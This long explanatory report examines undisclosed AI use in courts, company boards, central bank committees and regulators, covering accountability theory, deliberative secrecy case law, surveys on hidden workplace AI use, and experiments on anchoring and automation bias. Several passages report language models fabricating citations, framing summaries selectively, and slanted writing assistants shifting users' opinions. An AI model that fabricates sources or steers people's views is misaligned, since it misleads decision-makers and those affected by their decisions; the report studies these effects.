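# Undisclosed AI use in courts, boards, central banks and regulators, and its effect on accountability

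## How courts, boards, central bank committees and regulators answer for their decisions

Undisclosed AI use is the use of an AI system to prepare or make a decision without telling someone who had a right to know. It matters most in deliberative bodies, meaning people or groups with authority to decide after weighing evidence and argument. These include a judge sitting alone, a company's board of directors, a central bank committee that sets interest rates, and a regulator that grants licences or imposes fines. They all have considerable freedom in how they reach a decision and have to answer for it afterwards, though to different people and in very different ways.

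The AI systems used in this work are mostly language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text in reply to a written request, or prompt. One model can summarise a long file, compare two legal arguments and draft a judgment, so people can use it at almost any stage of a decision. Its text can be fluent but wrong, and may cite cases, quotations or sources that do not exist (fabricated citations, or hallucinations). A use log records who used which tool, when and for what task, ideally with the prompt and the output. Without a log, someone who reads the decision later usually has no direct way to tell that a model was involved.

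### What accountability consists of

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum, a person or institution that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. This definition is narrower than much ordinary usage. Bovens compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" when it is used, as it often is, as a general term of praise.

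The explanation must go to a particular forum, and the actor must feel some obligation to give it, even an informal one, as with a customary press conference. Propaganda does not count. The forum must have a real chance to question whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Scholars have long disagreed about whether consequences are also necessary. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens thinks that without at least the possibility of a sanction, an official is merely supplying information. He still prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because ombudsmen often have no power to punish anyone but still get results. The penalty may also come from outside the forum, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

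Transparency alone is not enough for accountability. Open documents help a forum, but no one in particular has to read them or ask about them. Orders and budgets are not forms of accountability either, because they direct conduct in advance rather than review it afterwards.

Bovens was writing about public authorities in the European Union and did not include private companies' boards among his examples, but the definition fits them fairly well, with the shareholders as the forum.

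Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which several people contribute to a decision and an outsider can seldom tell who contributed what. A forum can respond by holding the whole organisation liable, blaming whoever is at the top, blaming every member, or working out what each individual did. Bovens finds the last approach the most morally adequate. It also needs the most information about how the decision was made. Using a language model makes this approach harder, because part of the content then comes from something that no forum can summon or punish.

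Undisclosed AI use undermines the first step in this relation, the actor's explanation to the forum. If the actor leaves out the model, the forum asks about the wrong process and bases its judgement on the answers. An appeal court can still spot a legal error in a judgment whoever drafted it, and a run of bad interest rate decisions will still eventually show up in inflation. The forum mainly loses the ability to ask how the decision-maker reached the decision, and how much that matters depends on what else the forum can examine.

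### The four bodies compared

| | Courts | Company boards | Central bank committees | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge or a panel of judges | The directors, voting together | The committee's voting members | A commissioner, board or panel, usually with staff analysis |
| Who can expect reasons | The parties and the public | The company's shareholders, often in outline only | The legislature, the public and financial markets | The person or firm affected; the legislature |
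| What goes on record | Filings, evidence, the written judgment | Minutes and resolutions | Statement, votes, minutes; at some banks a transcript years later | The case file and the written decision |
| Who may ask questions | A higher court, working from the record | Shareholders at meetings; opposing lawyers in a lawsuit | Legislators at hearings; journalists | The parties; a reviewing court; legislators and auditors |
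| What can follow | Reversal on appeal; discipline; very rarely removal | A shareholder suit; loss of the directors' seats | A hostile legislative hearing; lost credibility; no reappointment | Judicial review, in which a court checks that the decision was lawful; a legislative hearing |

Judges have the strongest protection from outside pressure. They can lose office only "for very good reasons", so that they need not fear making unpopular decisions, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief*, a plain-language summary of one of its rulings. The ordinary check on their decisions is therefore appeal. An appeal court works from the record and the written reasons without questioning the judge, so this check depends heavily on those reasons being the ones that actually led to the decision.

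Nobody can appeal an interest rate, so rate-setters have to answer for their decisions mainly through explanation and questioning. At the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Open Market Committee makes the decision. Its twelve members are the seven governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank and four of the other eleven regional presidents in rotation, according to Free Government Information, a website about government documents. The Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meetings are not open to the public* lists the ways the committee accounts for itself, including a statement after each meeting, press conferences, and testimony to Congress at least twice a year. Minutes follow after three weeks and transcripts after about five years, according to the Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?*. The minutes give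 each member's vote. They describe the debate without identifying who argued what, as Federal Reserve History's *Transparency* notes, so outsiders must wait about five years to read a particular member's argument.

A central bank's chair can quickly change how much the bank explains. Kevin Warsh became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026, and at his first press conference, in June, the committee's statement was 132 words long, down from 341 in April. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reported that Warsh, like many economists, thinks markets rely too heavily on the bank's guidance. In October, Warsh announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 will deal only with strategy, and that he expects neither a rate vote nor a policy statement from it (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*). He expects two such meetings in 2028. He said the committee needs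 time for bigger questions. Neither change concerns AI, but outsiders now get shorter statements and can expect fewer of them.

### Why the law protects private deliberation

All four bodies do part of their work in private. Deliberative secrecy is the legal or customary protection of the discussions and drafts that come before a decision. Its rationale is that people think better when they can raise an idea and drop it without having to defend it in public later. Blake (2024), in *Supreme Court confirms need for Cabinet secrecy*, makes that case for both judges and government ministers, and adds that the public is entitled to a court's reasons for its published decisions. Mel Cappe and Yan Campagnolo explain that the judges in the Canadian ruling Blake discusses traced the deliberative secrecy of courts and the secrecy of Cabinet to the separation of powers. The judges put both on the same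 level as parliamentary privilege, which protects the autonomy of legislatures.

How far the secrecy of a body's deliberations is protected depends on what the body is doing. The Supreme Court of Canada had to decide the limits of that protection in *Commission scolaire de Laval v. Syndicat de l'enseignement* (2016). In June 2009 a school board's executive committee met to decide whether a teacher's judicial record was relevant to his job. It heard him, sent him out, deliberated in private, and then dismissed him by public resolution. His union's contract allowed dismissal only after "thorough deliberations", so the union called three committee members to testify about the closed session. The board objected that their deliberations were secret.

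The court let the questioning go ahead. The majority explained that judges have the fullest protection: the executive and the legislature cannot make them explain how and why they reached a conclusion. Administrative tribunals that decide cases have a weaker protection that is "not watertight", and a court can lift it when a party shows valid reasons to believe that the process broke the rules of natural justice, the basic requirements of a fair hearing. The school board had neither protection because it was acting as an employer, not as a judge. The majority also refused to adopt a general rule that the motives behind any collective decision are unknowable, partly because it would have shielded private corporations from testifying as well. They added that questions about process are hard to separate from questions about motive, and asking decision-makers whether they consulted a chatbot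 seems to involve both.

People who attend a closed board meeting have a duty to keep its contents confidential, and usually only the resolutions become public. But after the ruling, *In Camera Board Meetings May Not Always Be Private* warned that company directors could no longer assume their discussions would stay confidential.

Regulators' panels have stronger protection from disclosure when they are judging someone. Law360 Canada's *Deliberative secrecy for tribunals reinforced* describes a former teacher who asked for the notes of a panel member who had resigned shortly before the end of the teacher's hearing. The regulator still had the notes in its files. The court held that it had no jurisdiction to order their release, and added that it would have refused anyway because deliberative secrecy covered them. This fallback holding extended the protection to the notes of someone who had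 taken no part in the final decision. A court will open a panel's deliberations only for a party who already has some evidence of what went wrong in them, so a suspicion that the panel relied on a language model is hard to confirm.

Central banks have separated what they disclose from what they keep private within a single meeting. *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (Warsh, 2014) reviewed how the committee worked. Its members met over two days. On the first they argued freely, trying out hypotheses and abandoning them, and on the second each member stated a position and gave reasons. Warsh recommended publishing transcripts of the second day after five to ten years, but not recording or transcribing the first, which he thought needed a "safe space". He did want fuller minutes of the first day's debate. The Bank chose to publish the transcripts and accompanying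 staff briefings after eight years, and to release its minutes together with the decision, according to the London School of Economics (LSE).

An undisclosed practice at the Bank prompted that review. The Bank had long recorded its meetings to check the minutes and then deleted the recordings, as it confirmed at a parliamentary hearing in March 2014. In 1993, it took questioning from a congressional committee chairman for Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, to acknowledge that transcripts of a kind existed of his committee's meetings.

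Even justified secrecy has drawbacks. Baar's *Judicial Independence and Impartiality in the Aftermath of the Marshall Case* examines what followed the prosecution of Donald Marshall Jr., who spent years in prison for a murder he did not commit. Canada's Supreme Court held that judges did not have to disclose their deliberations to the inquiry into the case. Baar thinks the ruling was correct but limited what anyone could learn from the affair.

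Decision-makers also get a good deal of help behind closed doors from people who are not named. Judges have long used law clerks to research points of law and write first drafts, and they do not normally say which paragraphs a clerk wrote. The Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials* includes the Tealbooks, in which staff analyse the economy and describe the policy alternatives, so committee members can start from options that staff have framed. This help is lawful as long as the person with the authority to decide makes the decision. Undisclosed help is therefore not improper in itself, and an obvious defence of undisclosed AI use is that using a model is no different from using a clerk.

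### Where a language model can enter a decision

Suppose a nursing regulator receives a complaint that a nurse falsified patient records, and a panel of three must decide whether to suspend her licence.

Staff begin by gathering evidence and looking up how earlier panels treated similar cases. If one of them asks a language model for precedents, a fabricated citation can get into the file, and part of the justification then rests on a case that never happened. This is about the easiest problem for a forum to catch, because anyone can look the case up.

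In the next case, an employee has a model summarise a 600-page file and gives the panel the four-page result. Suppose the summary omits a colleague's statement that the ward's computer system often logged the wrong times. The nurse argued her case on the full file and does not know that the panel read only a summary, so she cannot object to the omission. The forum has less information and less chance to ask questions. A human summariser could have left out the same statement, but the nurse's lawyer could at least have asked that person why.

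During the analysis of a nurse's case, a member of the three-person panel might ask a model whether the evidence meets the legal test for misconduct, then read its answer aloud when the panel discusses the case in private. Deliberative secrecy covers that discussion. The nurse therefore cannot contest the answer, however much it influenced the panel, unless a member volunteers that a model was used or a court finds grounds to lift the secrecy.

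When the panel votes, the decision is the members' own in every ordinary sense if they examined the evidence and the model's output merely matched their conclusion. But if they took a six-month suspension from its output because that sounded about right, the problem extends to the actor in the accountability relation, because the people who would face the consequences did not really make the decision they are answering for.

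Drafting the reasons may be the most delicate stage, because the panel uses them to explain its decision. A model can turn a bare result into several pages of justification, including arguments that nobody on the panel had considered. A court on judicial review would then be testing a rationale devised after the vote. It might find nothing wrong, and a nurse who lost her licence would still not know why. The problem is worse with a judge, because nobody can later call the judge to testify about any difference between the written reasons and the actual ones.

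Finally, someone makes the record, perhaps using a model to turn a recording of the hearing into minutes. A mistake in the minutes misleads every later forum, even one that asks the right questions. The record could also show where AI was used earlier. If the regulator keeps a log of its AI use, a reviewing court with access to it could learn that a model wrote the summary and compare the summary with the 600 pages. Without a log, the court has to rely on what the employee remembers and is willing to say.

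## What counts as undisclosed use, and why people hide it

The employee who had a model summarise the nurse's file may not have broken any rule. The use was undisclosed if nobody told the people who were entitled to know about it.

### The definition

Telling someone about AI use counts as disclosure only if they still have time to act on it. Deciding who is entitled to be told is harder. The clearest basis is a rule, such as a court order or an office policy, that requires people to declare AI use. A direct question can also create an entitlement if it comes from someone the decision-maker answers to. The least settled basis is a right to check or contest the material, which the nurse had.

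The broader definition suits a study of accountability better than one that counts only breaches of an explicit disclosure rule. Under the narrower definition, undisclosed use could not exist anywhere that had not yet written such a rule, and the nurse would have no grounds for complaint. The narrower definition is simpler, however, and people will sometimes disagree about whether a particular use falls under the broader one.

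Use is unauthorised if it breaks the body's own rules, whether or not anyone discloses it. If a court bans public chatbots and a clerk tells her judge that she used one anyway, her use is unauthorised but disclosed to the judge. A tribunal member who uses the tribunal's own licensed model, and says nothing when a party asks about AI, is making authorised use of AI without disclosing it.

AI use is undetected while nobody outside the institution knows about it. That can change suddenly, for instance when a lawyer looks up a case cited in a judgment and finds that it does not exist. The use remains undisclosed even then, because the judge did not tell anyone.

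AI use is immaterial if it could not have affected the outcome or the stated reasons. The usual example is correcting spelling, and hardly anyone would claim a right to be told about that. But the person who used the model usually decides alone whether the use was material, and has an interest in deciding that it was not.

In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) distinguished passive non-disclosure, where people do not mention the model but would admit to using it if asked, from active concealment, where they hide it even then. A forum can overcome passive non-disclosure by asking. Some people do not know that the software they used contains a language model. Their use can still be undisclosed, since the forum does not know about it either, but it would be unfair to call it concealment.

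### Three audiences

Staff may hide their AI use from the judge or official they work for. A judge who has worked with a clerk for two years knows roughly how far to trust her summaries. If a model wrote the latest one and the clerk doesn't say so, the judge will trust it as if it were the clerk's own work.

A panel member may hide AI use from colleagues. One reason to have three people on a panel is that each brings a separate view. If two of them privately ask the same model the same question and then agree, the third may think they reached their conclusion independently.

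The whole body may also hide its use of AI from the parties or the public. Everyone inside it may know about the model and have approved it, but not mention it in the decision.

AI use can be disclosed to one audience and not to another. A clerk can tell her judge that she used AI, and the judge can then tell no one. The chair of a regulator can sincerely tell a legislative committee that the regulator does not use AI in its decisions, but this is good evidence only of what the chair knows, because staff may be using it without having told the chair.

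### Four hard examples

Suppose a law clerk uses a legal research service that puts an AI-written summary above its list of cases. If she skips the summary and reads the cases, the use is almost immaterial, although the software may also have chosen the order of the cases. If she copies the summary's account of a case into her memo without opening the case, the judge is entitled to know. That is true even if the court pays for the service and encourages clerks to use it, because that only means the use was authorised.

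Suppose a central bank economist writes a 30-page memo on wages, and an assistant uses a model to cut it to one page for a busy committee member. The assistant labels the page as AI-written, so the member knows. The page omits the memo's warning that the latest wage figures are unreliable. The other members, who have read the full memo, would want to know why their colleague seems so sure of the figures, and they have a fair claim to be told. The public has a weaker claim, because nobody outside the committee has a right to contest a particular staff memo. The same use of AI can therefore be disclosed to one audience, undisclosed to a second and of no legitimate concern to a third.

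Automatic transcription looks clerical, but it can affect a decision if the transcript is used in deliberation. A panel that hears witnesses on Monday may rely on the transcript when it deliberates on Thursday, and a dropped "not" could then decide the case. The parties should be told how the transcript was made, or at least get a chance to correct it. If a notice on the screen announces the transcription, everyone in the meeting already knows, and a transcript made after the vote cannot change the outcome. Minutes are a borderline case because they come after the decision but may be the only statement of the reasons that a later forum will see.

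The last example is the weakest candidate. A rate-setter asks a chatbot at home why job vacancies might fall without unemployment rising. She likes one of its explanations, reads the research on it and argues for it at the meeting. She might have got the same idea from a newspaper or her husband, and nobody would expect a footnote. Her colleagues can test the argument on its merits wherever it came from. A judge who did this would have an extra duty, because the parties should normally be able to respond to an argument that decides their case. Even then, they mainly need to hear the argument, and its origin matters much less once they can answer it. The case changes if the member has not done the reading and presents the chatbot's account of the research as her own knowledge. Her colleagues are then relying on an expertise that she did not apply. (Typing confidential figures into the chatbot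 would be a separate problem, and probably an unauthorised use.)

### What research on shadow IT found

Organisations had a similar problem long before language models. Researchers use the term "shadow IT" for software, hardware or services that staff use for work without the IT department's involvement or knowledge. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 academic works on it published since 2000 and treats secrecy as the defining feature. The paper uses "business-managed IT" for systems that departments run openly, and a shadow system becomes business-managed as soon as the IT department finds it.

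The newer term "shadow AI" puts more emphasis on permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes Silic and colleagues, who define it as "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". A judge's undisclosed use of an approved tool would not count as shadow AI under this definition, so figures for shadow AI can miss some of the undisclosed use that matters to a court.

The reviewers also recorded which causes researchers discussed. Shortcomings in the official systems and a poor fit between the IT department and the people it served each came up in 41% of the works. Slow IT departments came up in 21%, a lack of restrictions in 12% and staff being unaware of the rules in 8%. Most of the works were qualitative, and how often researchers discussed a cause may differ a good deal from how often it operates. One study in the review found that 80% of employees who broke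 IT standards did not know they were doing so. People mostly turn to unofficial systems for non-routine problems that the official ones cannot handle, according to Raković, Sakal and colleagues in *Shadow IT*, and a good deal of a deliberative body's work is non-routine.

Klotz and colleagues concluded that banning shadow IT altogether does not seem reasonable, given its benefits, and that a ban can damage motivation. But some of the works they reviewed favour strict bans for critical processes and highly regulated businesses, categories that could reasonably include a court or a licensing panel. Technical monitoring can enforce a ban, though staff can get around it.

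The obvious alternative is to provide better official tools, but the evidence for this is also mixed. Several works in the review expected it to reduce shadow use. In one study, however, people who used shadow systems found the official system just as useful as non-users did, so the researchers doubted that improving the official system would stop anyone. With AI, the approved tool may also be worse. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why your colleagues stay silent about their ChatGPT use* points out that companies recommend a "safe" AI platform while much more advanced models are available elsewhere.

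*Leaving the Shadow*, based on 35 interviews about 27 shadow systems, identified four outcomes after an organisation discovered one: it phased the system out, replaced it, handed it to the IT department or let the business unit keep running it. Staff who expect either of the last two outcomes have some reason to come forward, because the system stays in use with the organisation's knowledge.

### How many workers hide their use of AI

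The largest survey on the subject, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). More than 32,000 of them were workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 61% of employees who used AI had at some point avoided revealing it. This includes 19% who had done so only rarely and 42% who had done so sometimes or more often. The report's better-known figure of 57% for "non-transparent" use seems to be an average of the results for this question and another about presenting AI-generated content as one's own. The researchers think their figures may be too low, because people tend to under-report behaviour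 that reflects badly on them, even in an anonymous survey.

In the same survey, breaking workplace rules on AI, for instance by uploading company information to a public tool, was most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The researchers infer that outright bans may be ineffective. They may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence, because every use is a breach under a ban, whereas employees with no policy have fewer rules to break. The group working under a ban was also small, at 6% of respondents. Misuse sometimes comes before a ban. *Detecting Shadow AI* recounts that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after it found that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

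Other surveys give lower or higher figures, depending largely on the question:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 31,000 people | 52% of those using AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks |
| WalkMe, 2026 | 2,037 working US adults | 32.5% had passed off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% in 2025 |
| British workers | More than 1,500 people aged 16 to 75 | One third did not tell bosses or senior colleagues; 13% discussed it openly with them |
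| PagerDuty | Office professionals | 66% had used AI tools for work that they thought were not permitted |

The first result comes from *Detecting Shadow AI*, the second from Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026), the third from HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’*, and the last from TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*. WalkMe and PagerDuty are software companies and may have a commercial interest in the problems their surveys describe.

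WalkMe's figure fell 16 points in a year, which is the best sign that concealment is declining, at least in the United States. People may be hiding AI use less because colleagues now expect it. Or they may be hiding it as often as before but reporting it less, because they now consider a lightly edited AI draft their own work. Younger workers still seem uneasy. Half of the Gen Z respondents to a survey of 5,454 workers in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand felt guilty about using AI to produce work, according to Employment Hero's *Almost Half Gen Z Workers Are Hiding Their AI Use* (2026).

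### Why they hide it

Zhang and colleagues asked 180 users of language models whether they had ever kept their use secret, and 112 said they had. The researchers excluded people who were only protecting a sensitive topic, such as their health, and answers too vague to classify, then sorted the remaining 77 cases by reason. Moral doubts were the most common reason, at 34%. One person who used ChatGPT for writing felt it was cheating, because "I should be able to do that on my own". In another 20% of cases, people feared that others would judge their personality or attitudes, and in 10% they feared criticism of their abilities.

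The team then ran an experiment with 300 people in December 2023 and January 2024. Each participant imagined having used a chatbot for one kind of task and rated how likely they were to keep quiet about it. For a general information search, 40% would not mention the chatbot and 16% would hide it even if asked. For the other tasks, which included work tasks and academic writing, 72% would not mention it and 54% would hide it even if asked. The difference came mainly from how participants expected other people to judge them. The researchers found no significant effect of self-esteem, age or the other personal traits they measured. The data are fairly old and record only what people said they would do in an imagined situation. If the pattern holds in a court, a judge would admit to looking something up with a model much more readily than to using one to draft the reasons that an appeal court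 reads.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested whether people are right to expect a penalty in four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment. In the first, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work, and those in the AI group expected others to think them lazier and less competent. In the second, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. So people may still reject the usual defence of undisclosed AI use, the comparison with a law clerk, even if it is sound in principle.

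In the third experiment, 1,718 participants acted as hiring managers and were paid according to how well their chosen candidate performed. Those who never used AI tended to avoid candidates who used it daily, while frequent users preferred them. In the fourth experiment, with 1,006 participants, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann at the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants. They consistently found that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, by about 16% to 20%, according to the university's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

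Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, tested something closer to an official decision. They had 94 people imagine working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to medium. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller or larger, though a replication showed the same pattern. The researchers think disclosure strikes people as unusual, which in turn makes the director seem less committed and less authentic. If so, the loss of trust should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary.

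Professionals and their clients react similarly. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, gave 1,026 engineers identical code to review. The engineers rated its author's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped, and penalised women and older workers more. Reif's team found no such differences by age or gender, so it is unclear who is penalised most. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people assessed advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them.

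The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports findings by Schilke and Reimann that suggest exposure by someone else erodes trust more than admitting the use. Someone who cares only about being trusted may still do better to stay silent. If admission reduces trust by an amount *c* and exposure reduces it by a larger amount *e*, silence loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below *c*/*e*. If exposure does twice as much damage as admission, for example, admitting the use makes sense only if the person expects to be discovered at least half the time.

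### Bodies whose members have no manager

Most of this research concerns employees, and it applies fairly directly to the staff of a court or regulator. A clerk needs a good reference from the judge, so she has the same reasons to hide her chatbot use as any other employee. She may also have the same complaints about slow approval and poor official tools.

This evidence applies less well to the members themselves. No manager decides whether to hire or promote a sitting judge based on recent drafts, so the hiring experiment has little bearing on judges. Directors and central bankers do need reappointment, but only every few years. The shadow-IT research also depends on an IT department having some authority over the user. A court's administrators may be able to block a website on a judge's work computer, but they would struggle to discipline the judge for using it at home, and monitoring a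 judge's searches would raise questions about judicial independence.

Fear of colleagues' opinions probably carries over to small committees, though it is hard to guess how strongly. Participants in Reif's experiments judged strangers from a short description, and she has said the effect could be weaker among people who know each other. Committee members may have worked together for years. But they hold their seats because someone trusted their personal judgement, so admitting that a model helped with that judgement could be more embarrassing than admitting that it wrote some code. The doctors in the advertisements are a closer comparison than the office workers. People who do not use AI themselves also tend to judge its users more harshly, so one outspoken sceptic on a panel of three might be enough to stop the other two from disclosing their use.

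A litigant who dislikes a judge's use of AI cannot switch judges, as a patient might switch doctors, and is more likely to appeal. None of the experiments measured this effect. A body that mentions a model in its decision gives the losing side something to challenge, even if the model made no difference, and this may be a stronger reason for silence than any loss of trust. Because deliberations are secret, undisclosed use is also unlikely to be exposed.

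## How model output can change what a body decides

A judge's undisclosed use of a model matters more if the model changed the decision. A summary can leave out a fact that would have affected the result. An early answer can bias later judgement towards it, a draft can supply opinions as well as wording, and people may accept wrong advice that they could have caught. Few researchers have tested these effects on judges or regulators. Much of the best evidence comes from studies of doctors, whose answers are easier to mark as right or wrong.

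### Facts that a summary leaves out

The four-page summary in the nurse's case contained no false statement, but it omitted one colleague's remark about the ward's computer, so the panel read a simpler story. Any summary leaves out most of its source, and the choice of what to keep and stress (its framing) can favour one side even if every sentence is accurate.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries by 27 models with summaries by human writers. Framing was often more frequent in the models' summaries, and was particularly common in those about science and public health. News stories are quite different from case files, and more framing is not necessarily misleading. But readers may not be warier of a summary when it is slanted. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with about 1,200 people, in which some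 read a summary stressing the harms of something and others read one stressing its health benefits. Participants found the summaries stressing harms more useful but trusted both kinds equally.

The one experiment on legal readers is more reassuring. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, had 206 law students work through complaints, some with a one-sentence AI summary. The summaries made no difference to any measure of performance. However, unlike the nurse's panel, which had only the summary, the students also had the complaint itself.

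### The pull of a first answer

Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure or answer to pull later judgements towards it, even if it deserves little weight. Judges are prone to it even without AI. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites several experiments in which professional judges showed anchoring. If a judge asks a model for a suitable sentence before forming a view, the model's answer could easily become the anchor.

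Reaching a view before consulting the model is only a partial safeguard. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times, so wrong advice overturned a correct view in about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

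Laypeople may be easier to influence. In an earlier experiment, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their minds in about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed.

Whether people consult a model before or after forming their own view may matter less if the model is good. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources in either order. Writing down a provisional view first still has a clear advantage because it leaves a record of what the model changed.

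### Opinions that come with a draft

An AI model that helps a person with wording may also influence their conclusion. In the first large experiment on this, in 2023, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). People with a writing assistant biased towards one answer were twice as likely to argue for it, and more likely to say afterwards that they believed it.

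Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues then ran two experiments with 2,582 people, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning participants about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent this, and the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments.

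The likely reason is that drafting with a model is a different activity from writing. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026), which drew on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, found that reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them took up much of the effort writers would otherwise have put into working out what to say. The writers did not notice any influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text. A judge who drafts this way could therefore sincerely say that the model had only helped with the wording.

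These experiments used assistants that researchers had deliberately slanted, so they provide little evidence of how far an ordinary one would sway a judge. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) provides the best evidence on that, from a field experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. Some of the judges got access to JudgeGPT, an assistant built for the country's courts, and they wrote opinions containing more text that a detector classified as AI-generated. The researchers found little sign of change in how the opinions discussed women and religion. That test would not have detected a shift on a narrower point, such as how much notice a landlord must give.

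### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the tool gave no prompt. The nurse's panel would make the second kind of error, an error of omission, if it never asked about the ward's computer because the summary did not mention it.

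Training does not remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors each diagnosed six fictitious patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment.

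Citations can make wrong advice more convincing, which is worrying for courts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with a model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the model's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the model was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Both groups of cases are small, though the difference between them is very large.

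In a court order, a fabricated citation is much easier to catch than a real case that does not quite support the point for which a model cited it, and a busy judge may check only that the case exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

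Experiments with planted errors may exaggerate the problem, because real tools are usually wrong less often and their users have more at stake. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, some doctors received a chatbot's assessment. The researchers could not distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors who received no assessment, so wholesale copying seems unlikely.

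### When the model is right but judges differently

A model can also change decisions without making any mistake. The clearest evidence is an experiment in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which reused a test that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges. The judges considered an appeal by a military commander whom a tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes. Half saw a precedent that supported the conviction, and the others saw one that favoured reversing it. The commander was either remorseful and had worked for reconciliation after the war, or was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. His character was supposed to be legally irrelevant.

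Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, 25 times in each of the four versions, condensing the longest documents to fit. The precedent significantly affected the model's answers, but the commander's character did not. The reverse was true of the judges. The gap was widest when the commander was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction. The model upheld the conviction all 25 times, while about 40% of the judges did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

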